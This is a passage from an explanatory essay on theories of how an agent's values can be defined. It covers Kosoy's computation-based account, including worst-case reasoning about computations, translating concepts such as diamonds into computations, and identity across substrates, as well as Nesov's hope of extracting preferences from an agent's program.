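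Most people think some lives are worse than no life. When a reader asked how the theory could describe human values, Kosoy answered, "The short answer is, I don't know." She calls this apparent conflict the strongest objection to the theory, and says every solution she knows involves accepting something strange. Another reader suggested that people sometimes prefer not to exist only because evolution made them too averse to intense suffering. Even if the preference arose that way, it isn't necessarily mistaken.

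The 2025 post removes the original theory's requirement that an agent never count a computation as bad. In that theory, the agent could never rule out that the universe runs every computation, so an agent that judged by the worst case and hated some computation would have to assume that the universe ran it, whatever the agent did. The new definition starts from the possibilities in which the universe runs as few computations as the agent's beliefs allow, so the agent can try to prevent the computations it considers bad.

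The theory still relies on a contentious view of what matters. In the post, it makes no difference in itself whether a person exists in a human brain or on a supercomputer. Someone who wants to preserve an original painting, and wouldn't accept a perfect copy, would have to find a computation that only the original involves, and it isn't obvious what that would be.

Kosoy says the theory deals with changing concepts by asserting that facts about computations are the right concepts and providing ways to translate other concepts into them. Once the agent's values are translated into computations, new physics can't leave them undefined. But someone has to do the translation. If the agent's definition of diamonds used classical physics, the actual universe might not run the computations it describes, and the agent might conclude that there had never been any diamonds.

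### Finding the right definition

Nesov hoped for a fairly standard procedure for extracting an agent's preference from its program. But the same behaviour can fit many definitions of preference. If someone says she values her health but smokes, she may be failing to act on her values, or her values may include the pleasure of smoking. One could ask what she would want after long reflection, but different ways of reflecting could lead to different answers, and she would need some basis for choosing between them.

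Even a perfect procedure would only reveal what a person values. The woman who wants less suffering everywhere has a neighbour who cares only about human suffering. If both work out exactly what follows from their definitions and learn all the facts about flies, they will still disagree about the flypaper. They could then argue about whether suffering matters regardless of who feels it, but a proof that starts from either definition would be circular.
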